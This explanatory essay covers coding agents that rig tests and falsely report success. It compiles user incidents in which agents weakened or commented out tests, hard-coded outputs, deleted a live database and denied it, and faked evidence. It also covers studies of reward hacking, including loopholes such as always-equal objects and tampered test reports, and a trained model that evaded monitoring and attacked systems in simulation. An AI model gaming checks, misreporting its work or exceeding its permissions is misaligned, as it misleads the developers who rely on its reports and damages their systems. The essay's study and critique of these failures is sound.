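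Programmers can also notice the problem by watching what the program does. Ken Rimple, the other host of o11ycast, had asked an agent to build the order processing for a demonstration app. When he added telemetry, code that reports what a running program is doing, he saw that nothing was happening and found that the agent had written only stubs. Even a stub that a reader would miss among thirty new functions is obvious when no order goes through. A special case is harder to catch this way, because it does produce a result.

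Beck himself has had doubts about close supervision. In *Taming the Genie* (January 2026), he compared four prompts for the same programming task. Adding "code like Kent Beck" improved the names and the tests, but the design changed only when he spelled out the one he wanted. He had tried meticulous prompting and "excruciating attention" to every proposed change, and he suspected that encoding his own style was a mistake. He suggested having a million genies build the same feature, keeping the ones that succeed at the lowest cost, and repeating this across many projects. If success meant only passing the tests, the cheapest successful genies might be those that wrote special cases for them.

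By October 2026, Beck was recommending small steps again, this time on grounds of trust. Announcing a paid class, he wrote that the trustworthiness of code falls with the square of the size of a change (Beck, 2026). Taken literally, a change ten times as large would make the code a hundredth as trustworthy, but he gives no measurements, so the claim is better read as a rule of thumb. By trust he mostly means a team's confidence in its code and process, which testing and review can build whether or not the agent is honest.

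The agent's honesty matters more when the programmer relies on its report. Beck told o11ycast that early on he hadn't looked at the changes regularly enough. The agent would say it had implemented something, but it had commented out tests, and he didn't know how long he had missed this. He called the summary one of his agents wrote after each job "the press release of what I did for you". He wanted a second agent at the side of the screen to tell him what had actually changed.

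## The view that the false report is the real problem

A commented-out test takes seconds to restore once somebody knows about it, but Beck didn't know because his agent had told him the work was done. On this view, the false report is a more serious fault than the bad code. A user on Cursor's forum made this distinction in *Canceling Subscription for Malfeasance*, a thread active by early September 2025. The user wrote that people should expect mistakes and bad code from a language model, but that "masking failure with fake success" is different and "crosses a trust line."

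### What a rigged test takes away

If an agent can't fix the version of `is_prime` that reports every odd number as prime, it can stop and report "1 failed, 2 passed". The bug is still there, but anyone who runs the tests will see the failure. On many teams, a server runs the tests for every pull request and blocks the merge until they pass.

Now suppose the agent changes the third assertion to `assert is_prime(9) in (True, False)` and reports, "Fixed the primality check. All 3 tests pass." Only the second sentence is true. The programmer sees the tests pass and merges the change, which the server allows because it runs the same weakened test. A month later, a colleague's new feature uses `is_prime` to pick a prime number and picks 15. The colleague spends an afternoon searching the new code, since `is_prime` has a passing test for this mistake. The function is no worse than it was before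 the agent started, but the project no longer has a failing test to warn programmers about the bug.

Rigging also makes honest green runs less informative. Suppose an agent gets 80 fixes out of 100 right, and the tests, if left alone, catch 18 of the 20 wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.) What a green run is worth then depends on how many of those 18 failures the agent rigs:

| Failures rigged | Green runs | Wrong fixes among them | Chance that a green run means a correct fix |
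|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 2 | 98% |
| Half | 91 | 11 | 88% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80% |

In the last row, the green run is worthless as evidence, because 80% of the fixes were right before anyone ran a test.

The argument covers only bugs that the tests would otherwise have caught. If no test runs the code, rigging the tests removes no warning, and this was true of nearly two-thirds of agents' Python pull requests in Moran's study. When rigging does remove a warning, a programmer who reads the changes to the test file still gets one.

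Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur and investor, had a similar experience in July 2025 while building an app with an agent from the company Replit. On 17 July he posted that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and, "worse of all, lying about our unit test", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes his post from the next day, which said the agent had claimed the tests passed. He learned otherwise only when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain. Neither post makes clear whether the agent had changed the tests or only misreported their results.

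The same agent became notorious for deleting a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he restored it by hand. If he had believed the agent, the data would have stayed lost. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future.

### Can it do the work, and does it tell you when it can't?

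Research on trust has separate terms for these two questions, ability and integrity. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude of the person who relies on something, from trustworthiness, a property of the thing relied on. The model of trust it recommends most strongly, published by Mayer and colleagues in 1995, divides trustworthiness into ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person) and integrity (keeping to principles the person accepts). For a coding agent, ability is whether it can write a correct `is_prime`, and integrity includes whether it reports that it couldn't.

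A more capable agent can report its work less accurately. Suppose one agent completes seven tasks out of ten and correctly names the three it could not do, while another completes nine and reports ten. The second agent's user has to check all ten tasks to find the failure. If a task takes an hour by hand, the first agent leaves three hours of work. The second leaves one hour plus ten checks, so it is the better choice only if a check takes less than 12 minutes. This may be part of why programmers disagree. Someone who can check a result at a glance loses little to a false report and can treat it as one more defect.

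Baltes and colleagues also take from philosophy a distinction between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches how trustworthy the other party is. In their example, a person who relies on forged performance reports has trust that is justified but not well-grounded. The programmer who merged the weakened `test_nine` is in the same position. It is a little unfair to call that programmer gullible, because checking for a green run is good practice.

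Interviews from before coding agents became common show how recently candor became an issue. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company in July and August 2022. All had used GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as they typed. The researchers sorted the answers under ability, benevolence and integrity, but "integrity" covered how the tool worked, including privacy and copyright. Whether the tool reported its failures didn't come up under that heading, probably because a tool that only suggests code doesn't report that it has finished or tested anything.

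Some philosophers hold that a person who monitors someone can be disappointed by them but not betrayed. On that view, a Copilot user who read every suggestion could only be disappointed. A user who gives an agent a task and comes back half an hour later to read its summary has stopped monitoring, so they could feel something closer to betrayal. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, a 2026 paper on what such systems should be like, accordingly asks not only for correct results but also for "epistemic humility", which means communicating uncertainty and acknowledging limits.

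Developers also lose trust faster than they build it. One developer whom Wang and colleagues interviewed said it took three good recommendations to gain trust and one bad one to lose it. That is one person's estimate, but the researchers saw the same imbalance in other interviews. Distrust can also spread from one kind of statement to all of them. In *Chaotic, unreliable results from tools*, a bug report from 30 October 2025 or soon after, a Cursor user complained that the agent named one file path and used another. The user wrote that this kind of error "makes you lose trust even in the smallest bit the agent is saying."

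Ability and integrity are harder to separate in an agent than in a colleague. A reader commenting in 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The reader pointed out that recognizing one's own failure is itself an ability, and that today's models largely lack it. That is a good reason to be lenient when an agent wrongly calls a design sound, but a poor excuse for reporting that everything passes when pytest has just printed "1 failed".

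### What programmers called lies

Adam Taylor's complaint is one of the clearest cases of the records contradicting the agent. Taylor's 2026 post, *I Spent 140 Sessions Using Claude Code*, describes a database update that Claude reported as "All 7 SQL files applied cleanly — zero errors!" The command log showed that Claude had not applied one of the files and had never read the error log. Taylor was paying $200 a month for the tool because it wrote better code than its rivals, so the complaint wasn't about ability.

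*Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, a forum complaint Bowen posted in July 2025, is about deleted features, not tests. Between 5 and 9 July, he used Cursor with Claude Sonnet 4 to add a volunteer poll to a website, which he expected to take two hours but took more than 20 sessions. He wrote that the agent repeatedly announced "REPAIR COMPLETE" while the program failed to build, then erased the whole feature and denied it until he produced the logs. It eventually answered, "I must have deleted them. I have no record why." This may have been true if the deletion was no longer in the text the model could see, in which case the earlier denial was a bad guess. Bowen was also asking for a refund and a free year's upgrade, which gave him a reason to describe the damage in strong terms.

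The user who opened the thread *Canceling Subscription for Malfeasance* had spent two months on a website that was supposed to do calculations. The agent said it had built the calculator, but the figures on display were hard-coded. The user later said the agent had written working code until, after a few dozen corrections, it "just gave up and started hard coding values." Anthropic reported similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet after repeated failures. A reply from Cursor suggested that the model may have misread the request as one for a page design, where placeholder figures are normal. Another user added that once someone accepts placeholder data, the model treats it as the pattern to follow. A third said they first encountered this kind of behavior when an agent changed failing tests to match the program's output.

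Luu's case is worse in one respect, because the video that Codex faked in mid-2025 was the evidence he had asked for. A user who follows the advice to verify can still be deceived if the agent produces the evidence. Luu remarks in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that agents do things you would immediately fire a person for.

An agent can also mislead without saying anything false. The LessWrong essay *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* (2026) describes an example involving an instruction file rather than tests. Its author had set up Claude Code to reread a file of coding rules periodically and then output "I reread CLAUDE2.md". Claude opened the file and output the sentence each time, but it used an option that limits how much is read. On seven occasions it read only 5 to 30 lines, skipping about four-fifths of the file.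 The essay describes this under the heading "Claude lied to me", although the author concedes that the sentence was technically true. The report "All 3 tests pass" is also technically true when an agent has weakened one of the tests.

### The dispute over the word "lie"

In the ordinary sense, a liar says something he believes to be false in order to deceive. Logs can show that an agent's statement was false and that the agent had received a result that contradicted it, but not that the agent believed the statement was false or meant to deceive. One user in the *Malfeasance* thread objected, "The models don't lie, they make mistakes and hallucinate", where "hallucinate" means to make up plausible falsehoods. A third possibility, between lying and honest error, is that the model writes what a completion report usually sounds like, whether or not it is true. The user who wrote *Delusions of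 testing* suspected something like this, and blamed Cursor's standing instructions for announcements such as "I've successfully fixed the bug" when no testing had taken place.

A model's confession doesn't settle whether it lied. Lemkin said that Replit's AI "finally admitted it lied on purpose", according to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025). The *Malfeasance* poster got an apology for "deception" and a "breach of trust" after telling the agent about the cancellation and the complaint to support. But a model generates its confession in the same way as the original report, and an apology is the most likely reply to an angry user. Confessions can also be false. Futurecraft Pro's *The AI agent said 'done'* relays a bug report in which Claude Code presented an old file of test results as new. When the user objected, it first denied this and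 then "admitted" that the tests had never run, which was also untrue. A few days after the Replit story broke, the engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *Do not yell at the language model* that users shouldn't extract confessions at all, calling it "a really bad idea" to force a model to admit a mistake.

A model's written reasoning might be better evidence of intent. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* examined AI agents that had sent charities and other organizations emails full of invented claims, including one that presented a rejection as an endorsement. It found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate in the agents' reasoning. This is some evidence against deliberate deceit, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer, as Anthropic found with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the question of intent remains open.

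The usual reply is that a user who relies on the report is misled whether or not the model intended to deceive. The colleague who gets 15 from `is_prime` loses an afternoon in both cases. Simon Willison (2023) made this argument about ChatGPT inventing facts in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, before coding agents existed in their present form. He agreed that the models have no intentions and that treating them as people is a mistake, but he kept the word "lie" because new users needed a clear warning more than they needed the correct term.

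A commenter on the malicious-compliance essay objected that Claude can't follow every instruction, any more than a blender can, and that nobody expects a blender to explain what it can't do. Another answered that programmers are used to compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. A compiler that can't find a file it needs stops and reports the problem, and "doesn't pretend to have linked it anyway." Programmers would rightly reject a compiler that reported success after a failure, even though nobody thinks of compilers as honest. That seems enough to support the trust reading without any claim about a model's mind. It also fits a finding, cited by Baltes and colleagues, that people transfer their trust in a company to its AI agent. Even if a program can't betray anyone, the company that sold it can, and Bowen sent his demand to Cursor.

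An agent's intention matters for predicting what it will do next. If false reports are only a habit of wording, requiring the agent to paste the test output should prevent most of them. But if training has made the agent pursue whatever satisfies the check, it may comply with the new requirement in form only, as Claude did when told to reread a file.

### Relying less on the report

Beck returned to the problem in *Genie Tarpit*, on 29 April 2026. *Worth Reading*, a post on the ipSpace blog, quotes him as saying that the genie's "plausible deniability" approach to tasks "leaves it claiming success even though the code doesn't work at all." His answer to what should be done was "nobody knows." For now, programmers who distrust the report have to find out some other way whether the code works.

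The cheapest step is to rerun the tests from a copy the agent hasn't changed. In the `is_prime` project, two commands do it:

```
git checkout main -- test_primes.py
pytest
```

The first command restores the test file from the main branch, the team's shared version of the project, and the second runs it. If the assistant weakened, emptied or deleted `test_nine`, the restored test now fails. A function with the special case `if n == 9` still passes, so the programmer also has to read the change to the function or try a number that isn't in the tests, such as 15. Taylor checked the log of commands, which is better evidence than the model's summary because the software records it.

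The other response is to delegate less. Some of the developers Wang and colleagues interviewed already did this when the stakes were high. They accepted Copilot's code for a prototype, but only its suggestions for code that millions of customers would use. Bowen kept using Cursor but began saving his work to version control more often. Although Lemkin talked of lying, his final advice fits the view that the behavior is a defect. It was to "Accept your new role as QA engineer", which means the person who tests other people's software.

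Luu instead gave agents more work. He is comfortable releasing code that no person has reviewed if the testing is heavy enough, and he prefers randomized tests, in which a program generates many inputs. For `is_prime`, such a test could compare the function with a slow but reliable method on thousands of random numbers, and a special case for 9 would fail almost at once. He also has independent agents recheck each alleged bug, and asks them to inspect the code that produced a video as well as the video. But he found that, as of June 2026, the randomized tests models wrote by themselves missed basic cases, and good ones still depended heavily on direction from the user.

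## The view that training rewarded the wrong thing

Many programmers thought agents had learned to fake fixes in training, where they were scored on whether tests passed. Restoring the original test file can show a programmer that a fix was fake, but not why the agent faked it.

People who gave this explanation could mean either of two things. The modest claim is that training on test results taught models to pass tests by any means. If so, writing `return n in (2, 7)` is a bad habit learned in training, and better training tasks should weaken it. The strong claim is that the habit reveals a general tendency to do whatever earns a good grade, and that this tendency will appear in more serious settings. If so, a model that weakens `test_nine` to get a passing run might falsify a safety report for the same reason.

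One weakened test can't show which claim is right, because both predict it. The claims differ on what the same model will do when the task isn't programming or the stakes are higher.

### Blaming the training and reviewing the code

In *Respect the Spec* (2025), the programmer Edward Yang treats tests as part of a program's specification, along with the public functions that other programs rely on. People may sometimes need to change the specification, but not just to get through the day's coding. Yang had seen Claude Sonnet fail to fix a test and replace its contents with `assert True`. When Sonnet 3.7 was adding type information to a file, it chose a notation that did not allow a key named `pass`, a reserved word in Python. It renamed the key `pass_`, so any code that looked for the old name would no longer find it.

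Yang's second example doesn't involve tests, so the behavior he describes is already broader than the narrowest form of the modest claim. He attributed the problem to training and expected models to keep finding "some new and fascinating way to hack the reward function". But he treated it as a defect, concluding only that programmers should review the code and make sure the model hasn't changed the specification.

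*Mitigating Claude Code Reward Hacking issues* similarly attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, with the caution "as far as my understanding goes", and offers an instruction file as the remedy. The file forbids invented data, because Claude Code had used it to validate tests that didn't work with real data. It also forbids code that catches errors, because such code can hide a failure, and comments, because some had misdescribed the code. But many programs need to catch errors, for example when a file is missing. A ban on comments also removes labels such as "# special case for test XYZ", which Anthropic had advised users to look for.

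A third programmer created the faulty target himself. In *My AI Hacked Its Reward System*, he describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler and telling it that its "reward signal" was the share of tests that passed. Claude reached 341 out of 348, or 98.0%, then left the last seven failures alone and added easier tests. Under his formula, it could have reached 99% by fixing four of the seven failures or, without improving the compiler, by adding 352 easy tests.

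When he pointed this out, Claude agreed that it had been "gaming the reward signal" and went back and fixed the hard bugs. He wrote that targets for an AI are like performance targets for employees, and that if they are flawed, the AI will eventually find a way to game them. He had seen both agents and human engineers rig tests.

The "reward" in this case was a sentence in a prompt, and nobody was training the model. A badly chosen target in the instructions can therefore produce the behavior, so a programmer who sees it can't assume that the training target was to blame. The two causes could also combine, if training on scores makes a model more likely to pursue any score a user mentions.

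*Vibe Coding*, a blog post about what its author calls the reward function trap, also argues that the faster programmers can build software, the more important it is that they understand each assumption in the code.

### Who saw a warning

The strong claim came mostly from people who work on AI safety or follow it closely. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* predicts that the harms will grow as companies use AI for open-ended work that is hard to oversee. *We need to RL less*, a later LessWrong post, calls reward hacking the main way current models are misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their developers intend. It hypothesizes that companies apply so much reinforcement learning to programming that an obsession with getting a good score crowds out a model's other values.

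Some discussions included both users' experiences and safety concerns. The programmer whose Claude Code kept hard-coding the outputs for n = 1, 2 and 3 was replying to a LessWrong post about Anthropic's disclosure. The post treated the disclosure as a sign that old failures of reinforcement learning were coming back, and the programmer added that the problem also occurred outside training. Another commenter blamed the grader, since unit tests are a crude measure of good work, and argued that training would have removed the special-casing if an older model had checked whether the new one was really doing the task.

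Another commenter raised a case from Anthropic's system card that fits the strong claim poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to speed up a program that trains a neural network. It made the program seven times as fast with every test passing, but its further changes made some tests fail. It then wrote code that recognized the test's settings and filled in the expected values, rather than returning to the working version. The final program was slower than that earlier version, which a model that simply pursued the best score would have kept. The commenter thought this looked more like a habit triggered by failure, though the model may just have lost track of its earlier work.

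Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed case from personal use for the strong claim in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, they often stopped early and reported the work as finished without mentioning what they had left out. They tended to skip the harder parts, where a failure would have been obvious. Yet when he asked whether the model had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't.

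Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded models for skipping such parts without saying so, because graders had trouble checking the work. He calls the resulting behavior "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it would ultimately be catastrophic if nobody solved it. He does not think the models have coherent hidden goals or intend sabotage, and he gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year. He also shares the view that the problem is one of trust, writing that he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest.

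He often leaves agents running for a long time on very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and he expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see much less of this. That may be one reason it is hard to find working programmers who drew the strong conclusion from tests rigged in their own projects. Another is that the conclusion concerns settings most of them never see, and a programmer who has restored `test_nine` and fixed `is_prime` has already solved the problem at hand.

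### Whether an optimizer can cheat

In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* (December 2025), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter argued that machine learning systems optimize a reward without distinguishing between cheating and solving the problem in a useful way. If what people call cheating is the most effective strategy, the system will cheat, so on his account a rigged test is not evidence about the model's character.

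Examples from older, simpler systems support his view. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a program that was supposed to win a virtual boat race but drove in circles collecting bonus items, and a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that learned to recognize scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients. Both did so without any concept of cheating. The X-ray system learned from labeled examples, without reinforcement learning, so the problem can arise wherever a measure stands in for the real aim.

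Reiter's argument is a good reason not to call the model wicked, but it doesn't make the strong claim less worrying. If a system treats fixing the code and rigging the test as equally good, it may also treat an honest safety report and a false one as equally good. His argument also applies most directly to training. Experiments are needed to find out whether an agent still behaves as if it were being scored when it works on a customer's code.

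Reiter was more troubled by the people involved. He wrote that academics want impressive results and AI companies treat benchmarks as marketing, so both have reasons to ignore the cheating. He said that no ordinary developer he had worked with would bypass unit tests this way, because developers need the tests to produce good software. Beck and Osherove, however, had seen programmers behave less well than Reiter described.

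### What models learn from tasks they can rig

The modest claim holds only if training on riggable tasks can produce models that rig tests. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it can, and that models which learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways. Outsiders could not repeat the work exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt with four models that anyone can download, two from the Olmo 3 family and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who wrote the paper, worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

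Researchers trained models on hard programming contest problems and left three loopholes open. A model could return an object that counts as equal to everything, which would satisfy both `is_prime(9) == False` and `is_prime(9) == True`. It could also end the program with a success code before the tests checked anything, or alter the test report so that failures appeared as passes. The model earned the main reward if the tests passed, even if it had used a loophole.

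In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most of the settings the researchers tried. In another version, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing them. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

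Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model happens to try, so an open loophole isn't always enough to teach it to cheat. The research group EleutherAI had a similar difficulty. Its researchers report in *Investigating reward hacking* that they weren't making progress with reinforcement learning and switched to training models directly on 371 examples of exploits.

Anthropic's disclosures about its own training support the modest claim with less artificial evidence. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Anthropic has some alignment problems* (2026). In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. It did this even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer, apparently because other training tasks had included one. During a later freeze of about a month, Anthropic flagged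 more than 10% of its training tasks for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. The disclosures concern 2026 models, but they show that Anthropic, which made the assistant in most of the 2025 complaints, had faulty training tasks, and that a habit from one kind of task spread to others.

### Whether the cheating spreads to other conduct

The strong claim requires evidence of misconduct beyond rigging tests. Golechha and colleagues tested their trained models for other kinds of misconduct and did not find consistently high rates. One of the smaller Olmo models misbehaved in 65% of trials on an evaluation called Frame Colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% on three others. The researchers also trained a comparison model in the same way with the loopholes closed, and it also drifted slightly towards misconduct, which made the effect of the cheating harder to isolate.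 The larger Olmo model showed a clearer increase over its comparison model.

Two of the four models already scored worse on the misconduct evaluations after training on the artificial documents, before any reinforcement learning. Some of the change may therefore have come from text about cheating rather than from rewards for it.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained GPT-OSS 120b and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding tasks, letting them find the loopholes themselves. Kimi's most common method was to hard-code the expected outputs. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it did so. In one set of tasks, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the test commands with a dummy that always reported success. The researchers had thought no single trick would work throughout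 that set, which had many kinds of test.

Both models then cheated more on coding tasks they had not seen in training. But they scored close to zero on the six kinds of misconduct evaluation Anthropic had used, except for one that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training too. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling the model during training that reward hacking was evil and must never be done. The cheating dropped briefly and then returned, and nothing else changed.

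Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and perhaps a slight drive to use them. On new tasks, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and stopped, whereas a model driven above all by high scores should have searched thoroughly for loopholes. The researchers admit that they may not have trained the models hard enough, and nearly all their tasks involved software. Still, the experiment shows that frequent cheating on tests can occur without broader misconduct, and programmers who treat a rigged test as a local fault can reasonably cite it.

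### Models that side with the grader

One version of the strong claim doesn't require malice. A model might have learned to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful work, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that has learned to help the user.

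In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of artificial documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost, and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty, and leaders who want the task done. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but they could finish a coding task only by using it.

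If a model ignores the grader, it should not break its promise more often just because the grader is the one who wants the task completed. The researchers therefore compared the two copies, and did so with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in the same training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader wants completion, leaders want honesty | Broke the promise: grader wants honesty, leaders want completion | Difference |
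|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader favored completion changed little. Learning that the grader favored honesty nearly stopped the lying, even though the leaders now preferred completion. The late version's good behavior therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

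Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. They tested four versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later versions were more likely to follow the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. The results changed much less during training when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was uneven, though, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

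These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and customers never used them. The result supports the view that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how much remained in the assistants programmers complained about. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, also warns against inferring reward-seeking from a rigged test. A model may have learned the narrow habit of adding an instruction to skip difficult tests, without reasoning about a grader.

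The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, apparently the ones Yudelson and Ivanov describe. On one choice of coding style, the difference in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS 120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. If these are the same models, learning to rig tests made them more likely to try to satisfy a grader without making them generally malicious. The two studies would then be compatible, and the strong claim would hold for reward-seeking but not for bad character.

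A model that seeks only reward can still do serious damage. In July 2026, as Rogero recounts, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several others over the internet, apparently to cheat on tests. Anthropic then studied the problem by training a model the size of its Claude Opus models on 80 of the company's own training tasks that it knew the model could rig, according to *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). In simulations, the model, which Anthropic calls Hacker-Opus, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. Mowshowitz reports that its rate of reward hacking rose from 37% to 97% when the task was impossible. This resembles programmers' complaints in 2025 that agents rigged tests after honest attempts had failed.

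Anthropic chose those 80 tasks because they were faulty, so Hacker-Opus shows what bad training can do but doesn't show how an ordinary assistant behaves. Still, it is strong evidence that a habit learned on coding tasks with riggable tests can spread beyond the tests.

### How people responded

Working programmers seem to have said little publicly about Anthropic's November 2025 paper. Most of the visible response came from researchers, who tried to repeat the result and disagreed about how general it was.

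Its subject did come up on Hacker News in December 2025, in an argument about a different article. A commenter named godelski argued that companies already train models to deceive, though unintentionally, because graders can't penalize errors they miss, so training rewards answers that merely look right. He or she compared this to a math exam, where a grader who looks only at the final answer will reward a student whose mistakes happen to cancel out. A grader who reads the working is much harder to fool. A test suite also checks only the result, while a programmer who reads the diff is closer to the grader who reads the working.

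The other participant, GavCo, accepted that models can deceive and thought they sometimes should, for example in a game that depends on bluffing. But GavCo saw no plausible way for current training to produce a model that fakes its whole good character. godelski replied that this would follow naturally from training on measures that don't match what the trainers want. The o3 results, seven months later, partly supported each view, since they showed honesty that depended on the grader but no plan to conceal a different character.

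Hacker-Opus got a livelier reaction, though again mainly from people who follow AI safety. The journalist Kelsey Piper was at first reassured by its normal behavior in ordinary chats, then wondered whether the wrong text on a web page could trigger its other behavior. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that this shouldn't reassure anyone, because behaving normally made the problem harder to detect.

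## How often it happens in real projects and what it costs programmers

How often coding agents rig tests in ordinary projects matters to the dispute between the three views. If agents do it about as often as people, a team can treat it as a familiar defect with familiar remedies, but if they do it far more often, the comparison with careless colleagues no longer fits. The effect on programmers matters too, because someone who has lost an afternoon has a different complaint from someone who no longer believes what the agent reports.

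The evidence comes from pull requests, logs of programmers' sessions with agents, and surveys. Nobody collected any of it to catch test rigging, so the figures are easy to misread.

### Agents and people in the same projects

Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, made the closest comparison. They collected 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Coding agents had left traces, such as their name on a commit, in 18,375 of these. People wrote most of the others, though some may have used an agent that left no trace.

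The researchers counted the existing tests that lost their only assertion when a pull request modified them. This happened to 458 of the tests modified in agents' pull requests (0.79%) and 1,658 of those modified in people's (0.49%). At face value, agents removed a test's only assertion about 1.6 times as often as people did.

Milanese and colleagues reached no conclusion on whether agents weaken tests more often than people. One reason is that most pull requests stripped no tests, while a few stripped many. Using a statistical model, they estimated that agents did this far less often than people in a typical project, but more often in 22% of projects. In seven projects, agents did it more often by a margin too large to attribute to chance, and no project had an equally clear difference in the agents' favor.

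Agents can strip a larger share of tests than people overall, even if they do better in most projects. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents and people each modify 1,000 tests in each of ten projects. In nine of the projects, agents strip no tests and people strip two. In the tenth, agents strip 80 and people strip 30, so a team there would be right to worry. The overall rate is then 0.80% for agents and 0.48% for people, although agents did better in nine of the ten projects.

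The researchers also didn't inspect the stripped tests. If a programmer moves a test's assertion into a shared helper function, the test no longer contains an assertion but is as strict as before. An unknown share of both percentages comes from this kind of tidying.

The measure also misses most of what programmers complained about. If an agent changes the third `is_prime` test to `assert is_prime(9) in (True, False)`, or even to `assert True`, the test still contains an assertion. A special case or a stub doesn't change the test at all. As a rate of test rigging, 0.79% is therefore inflated by innocent edits but leaves out most kinds of rigging.

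Other figures from the same pull requests don't make agents look worse than people:

| What the researchers counted | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Modified tests that lost their only check | 0.79% | 0.49% |
| Modified tests in which at least one assertion was removed or rewritten | 14.0% | 13.9% |
| New tests without an assertion | 6.4% | 10.6% |
| Test-only pull requests that deleted a test | 4.6% | 8.1% |

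The first and third rows are simple counts. The other two are estimates for a typical project, comparing changes of the same size. People put checks in helper functions somewhat more often than agents do, which may explain part of the gap in the third row.

Deleting a test in a merged pull request is often routine cleanup, which may help explain the last row, surprising as it is after so many complaints about deleted tests. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs, which found that people deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code being tested no longer existed. They suspect that agents delete tests mainly when a change requires it and do less optional cleanup. That difference would reflect the work agents do and wouldn't show that they are more honest about failures.

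The pull requests with agents became common only from mid-2025, and projects merged 40% of them in the last two months of the study, March and April 2026. The comparison is therefore weighted towards models later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the subject of the first complaints. Programmers and agents worked together on each of these pull requests, and the records don't show which of them removed a given check.

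### Weak tests and rigged tests

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests that five agents wrote between December 2024 and July 2025, the period when the complaints began. They found that 80.2% of the changes contained only weak checks or none.

A weak test is rigged only if the agent used it to hide a failure. Suppose an agent writes `assert is_prime(9) is not None` from the start. The test is nearly useless, since it passes whether the function returns True or False, and it may falsely reassure someone who reads only its name, but the agent hasn't hidden a failure. The same line is rigging if the agent substitutes it for `assert is_prime(9) == False` after seeing that test fail. Telling the two cases apart requires the earlier version of the test and the result of the failing run. Banik and colleagues classified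 only the lines that each pull request added, so their classification can't make this distinction.

The 80.2% is also hard to interpret because it is based only on added lines. If an agent renames a variable in a file full of good assertions, the new lines may contain none, and the change counts as having no check, so the researchers looked separately at new files, where the added lines are the whole file. The share with a strong check ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code, the agent that attracted most of the complaints about rigged tests. Codex had written 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure describes Codex better than it describes the other agents.

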